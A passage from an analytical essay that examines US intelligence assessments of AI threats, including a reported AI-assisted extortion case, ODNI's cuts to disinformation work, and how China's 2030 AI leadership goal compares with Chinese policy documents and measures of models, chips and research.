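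In 2023 the agencies admitted that Russia's cyber activity around the war in Ukraine "fell short of the pace and impact we had expected". Having overestimated a capable adversary, they had reason to be cautious and wait for results, but by March 2026 there were results to report.

### Gabbard's account of the extortion case

Gabbard went further than the written text when she presented it to the Senate on 18 March 2026. In the prepared remarks that ODNI published, she said that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain". Her one example was from August 2025, when "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort data from government, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions.

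This is almost certainly Anthropic's August case, because the date, method and list of victims all match. Her summary is accurate but leaves out the names Anthropic and Claude, the number of victims, and the most important finding, which was how much of the work the AI had done. She also spoke of "actors", while Anthropic described a single criminal. Anthropic published its report in August, but the operation had begun earlier.

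Accounts differ on who was responsible. Defense One reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation, but her prepared remarks do not name a country, and Anthropic did not link the August case to any government. She may have departed from her text, but more likely the August case was confused with the November one, which Anthropic did attribute to China. The attribution matters because the August case is evidence of what one criminal can do with a commercial tool, and blaming China makes it look like evidence about a state that already has skilled hackers.

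### What case reports cannot show

Each company sees only its own services. OpenAI can read what an operation asks ChatGPT to write but may lose track of the text once someone posts it elsewhere, while a social network sees the post but often can't tell what produced it. Neither can see a model that an attacker runs on private hardware. This is a particular problem for the judgement about the PLA, which has strong reasons to run Chinese models on its own machines. Even a large programme of that kind could be missing from American companies' reports. The companies also tend to catch careless operations, so the weak results of 2024 may partly reflect which operations they found.

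Attribution is also uncertain, and AI makes it harder by removing the language mistakes that, as Axios notes, used to give foreign operations away. Even when analysts identify the right country, its government may not be responsible. In 2024, ODNI warned that people outside Beijing's direct supervision might try to influence the US election in ways they thought Beijing would like.

Views and likes measure reach rather than persuasion. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested persuasion in an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read real foreign propaganda and about 44 percent of those who read articles written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The experiment will exaggerate the effect in ordinary life, because it made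 people read an article and questioned them immediately. Still, the results suggest that the operations of 2024 failed mainly because hardly anyone saw them, so their low engagement is only limited reassurance about an operation that reaches an audience.

### The missing passage on disinformation

Defense One found that the March 2026 hearing, like the edition itself, lacked "any meaningful mention" of AI in election interference and disinformation. It linked the omission to decisions by the Republican party and the Trump administration, which had pressed social media companies to end moderation, forced universities to stop monitoring programmes and closed a State Department office. It added that allied governments were still warning about the threat. The day before the hearing, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

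ODNI had cut its own work on the subject the previous August, when Gabbard announced a reorganisation that would shrink the office by more than 40 percent. The plan wound down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the agencies' work on foreign influence, including the 2024 election updates. ODNI said the centre duplicated work done elsewhere and that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech and censoring political opponents.

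The first reason does little to explain the omission, because if other parts of the government were doing the same work, the National Intelligence Council could have drawn on it for the assessment. The second comes closer, but the agencies can describe what a foreign government posts without anyone having to remove it. ODNI would have had a better defence if it had argued that AI propaganda achieved little in 2024, but it did not give that as a reason for the cuts. That year it had concluded only that AI had not yet revolutionised influence operations. In the 2024 edition, the agencies told Congress how they thought China, Russia and Iran might each approach the coming election. The 2026 edition, published eight months before the midterm elections, had no equivalent.

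## China's aim to lead in AI by 2030, checked against policy documents and measurements

The 2025 edition was the first to give a date by which China wants to lead in AI. China's government had published that date, 2030, in July 2017. The agencies added the aim of displacing the United States, which is not in the Chinese goals. By late 2026, China was ahead of the United States on some measures of AI and behind on others, so either country could already be called the "most influential AI power", depending on the measure.

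### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, ODNI wrote that China would "remain the top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness". The passage covers the ways Beijing acquires technology, from public investment to espionage, and does not mention AI. The China chapter mentions 2030 only in forecasts about space technology and the commercial space industry. The agencies wrote that China intended to match or surpass the United States in space by 2045, but made no such statement about AI.

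In 2024, ODNI listed AI among China's five priority sectors, alongside advanced power and energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors, but still gave no date for China's aim to lead in AI. To show the scale of investment, it cited a state-owned company that had signalled it would put at least $13.7 billion into emerging industries. AI was one of four examples of those industries, so the figure doesn't show how much would go to AI.

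In 2025, ODNI kept the five sectors in the same order and replaced the $13.7 billion with "hundreds of billions of dollars" of government investment in priority technologies, again without a separate figure for AI. It added "surpass the United States" to its list of China's aims in science and technology. Then came the sentence about a strategy to displace the United States in AI by 2030. Much of the material around that sentence was a year old:

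| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI firms | "already world leaders in voice and image recognition", video analytics and mass surveillance | the same words |
| Uses of AI | smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, drug discovery, "intelligent weapons platforms" | the same list, with "S&T innovation" in place of drug discovery and "platforms" cut |
| Rules for AI | China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative | China announced "initiatives" |
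| 7-nanometre chips | progress "using existing equipment" | progress using "previously acquired" equipment |
| Leadership by 2030 | no mention | strategy to displace the United States |

In March 2026 the agencies wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They dropped "almost certainly" and replaced "most influential AI power" with "global AI leader". In the same edition they also said Beijing had the more defensive aim of depending less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

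### Where the date comes from

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives three stages:

| Year | Level of AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | in step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
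| 2025 | major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 21 percent a year for a decade. The State Council acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

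It also claimed that China already led the world in voice and visual recognition. The agencies made nearly the same claim in 2024 and repeated it in 2025. The claim may well have been true throughout, but by 2025 it was a poor measure of China's position in AI because the competition had moved to large language models.

China's stated goals do not name the United States, and becoming a "primary AI innovation center" is a weaker goal than to "displace" it. Several countries can be at a world-leading level at once, and one can become a major centre without another ceasing to be one. The Chinese adjective translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, means "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre" is also a possible translation. *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article in a Chinese trade magazine, uses the stronger "premier".

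Still, the agencies' reading is reasonable. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage" and occupy the "commanding heights" of AI. If *zhuyao* means "primary", the United States would have to give up first place. The agencies also had to infer that China's purpose was to displace a particular rival, which helps to explain why they attached a probability to a public strategy.

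### What later policy changed

The 2017 plan remains in force, according to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In August 2025, five months after the 2025 edition, the State Council added a policy known as AI Plus, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The policy covers six fields, including industry, consumption and public services. Its main targets are for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy also calls for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

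These targets are for the use of AI, and none of them is to overtake another country. They are also loosely defined. Smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars, so much of the increase could come from people replacing old phones as they normally would. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

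AI Plus therefore changes the emphasis of China's AI policy, but the State Council didn't withdraw the 2030 goal. Under the new policy, China also seeks open-source projects with international influence and promises to help developing countries build AI capabilities. A follow-up policy for factories, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. More recent plans have focused on adoption. In September 2026 the industry ministry set a target of spreading AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

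China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, and it runs to 2030, the target year of the 2017 goal. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the 2021 plan.

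### A race for supremacy or a drive for adoption

Many people in Washington see AI development as a race with China. US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip Hass played at the start of the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* explains the argument for this view, then questions it. According to the argument, the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would gain a permanent advantage, so the United States should move as fast as it can and deny China chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this thinking made chip restrictions the main way to slow China down under President Biden.

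The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a Chinese race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan similarly describes Chinese companies competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Exceptions include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who both talk about AGI.

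Both sides can quote Chinese planning documents. Chorzempa found military metaphors in the new five-year plan, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and a call to win the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. He thought it strikingly similar to the US AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the same forum, Paul Triolo noted that the Chinese planners also want to "explore" AGI. That wording is weak compared with the detailed provisions for computing networks, data and industrial use.

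In his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, Chan attributed China's focus on adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to limited access to computing power and capital. If the shortages matter more, China might start to behave more like the American laboratories once it has enough chips. In the DigiChina forum, Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, gives a domestic reason for the policy. More of China's scientific breakthroughs happen in state universities and institutes than in companies, and the government has long struggled to get businesses to use them, a problem that would exist even without export controls.

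The evidence favours the view that Chinese officials spend most of their effort on getting AI adopted. This does not contradict the agencies, which wrote about influence and never mentioned AGI. A government could try to become the most influential AI power by supplying factories, phones and foreign markets with cheap, good-enough models. The 2025 sentence is not evidence that Beijing is trying to build AGI, like OpenAI or Anthropic.

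### The supporting claims

The agencies were right about the boom in Chinese AI models, but the number of models is a poor measure of their quality. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, two months before the 2025 edition's information cut-off, was better evidence of quality. It came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. The 2025 edition does not name DeepSeek. Its AI paragraph names no company, so this may be a matter of style, but the paragraph also omits that a Chinese laboratory had nearly caught up with the American leaders on some tasks.

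**Seven-nanometre chips.** Factories print circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths make finer patterns. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so its factories rely on older deep ultraviolet machines, which use 193 nanometres. The factories can still make 7-nanometre chips (the number labels a generation of chips, not a measured size) by exposing each fine layer several times. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment, so fewer chips work. This is why ODNI expected China to struggle with quality and volume.

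That judgement has held up fairly well. Arcesati wrote in early 2026 that breakthroughs in both the 7–10 and the 3–5 nanometre ranges were still priorities, with up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in further subsidies reportedly planned for chip companies. The agencies mentioned 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining but not for AI, the most important use here, although Huawei was already selling AI chips of that generation. The Trump administration has also loosened export policy, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers. Arcesati expects Beijing to use such imports for demanding work while Huawei and others catch up.

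The agencies wrote that "technology sectors" could make up "as much as" 23 percent of China's GDP by 2026, citing "some forecasts". They did not identify the forecasts or define "technology sectors". China's new five-year plan has a much lower target for a narrower category, 12.5 percent of GDP from core digital industries by 2030, according to *China's 15th Five-Year Plan Embeds AI Across Its Entire Economy*, a Tech Jacks Solutions trade brief that credits Reuters. Both figures could be right if the forecasters counted products such as electric cars and batteries. In that case, the 23 percent would mostly reflect manufacturing and be weak support for a claim about AI.

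The agencies' figure of up to 80 percent for China's share of US economic espionage cases was four years old in 2025. It probably comes from the Department of Justice, which used to report that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That share depends on where prosecutors look, and from 2018 to early 2022 the department ran the China Initiative, a programme for finding cases linked to China. More recent evidence specific to AI was available from a single case, though one case cannot replace a statistic. In February 2025 a grand jury charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with economic espionage over secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

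### Where China stands in late 2026

The strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a clip that Hass played, saying that China was second and "trailing substantially". A gap of months is substantial for the most difficult research or hacking, but it matters very little for a shop that wants a chatbot.

China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In August 2026 Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) described them as the preferred choice of "an increasing number of global users", but Xinhua is a state news agency and gave no figures. Some independent support comes from Longpre and colleagues, whose *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with about 17 percent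 of the total over a year. Downloads are an imperfect measure because one company can download a model many times, or download it once and serve millions of people. The US government evidently takes the competition seriously. Chorzempa points out that its AI Action Plan refers to the "geostrategic value" of having good American open models.

Computing power is harder to compare. A Chinese vice minister put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua. One exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 a second at 16-bit precision, so the total would equal roughly 2.2 million of them:

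2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million.

If officials counted at 8-bit precision, at which the chip runs twice as fast, the estimate falls to 1.1 million. Xinhua does not say which precision they used or how much of the capacity is in use. There is no comparable official US total, but spending suggests a large American lead. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, and they have since raised their plans. China also seems to use its hardware less efficiently. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States, and describes many small data centres competing for scarce chips.

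China's rank in AI research depends on the measure used. The State Council ranked China second for AI papers and patents in 2017. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that China had moved into first place, with about 23 percent of the world's AI publications in 2023, but that American institutions still produced more of the hundred most cited papers. Those figures predate the recent growth of research inside companies, which often don't publish their best work.

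Influence over rules is the hardest to measure, but Beijing is plainly seeking it. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* compares three five-year plans. In 2016 China wanted to "participate in" global economic governance, in 2021 to participate actively, and in 2026 to "lead" it, partly by proposing international rules for AI. In July 2026 the government followed up with a plan to cooperate with other countries on computing power, open-source models, standards and AI ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

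Suppose a bank in Jakarta adapts a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on Nvidia chips in an American company's data centre. The influence would count as Chinese if measured by downloads and as American if measured by revenue. If Washington blocked further chip sales, the bank might be unable to expand its service. Beijing could do little about a model the bank already had, although the model's answers on subjects such as Taiwan might still reflect Chinese censorship.

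With enough banks like this one, China could become the most influential AI power in much of the world even while the United States still has the best models. China would find it harder to become the "global AI leader", the agencies' 2026 phrase, if by that they meant leading in model quality.
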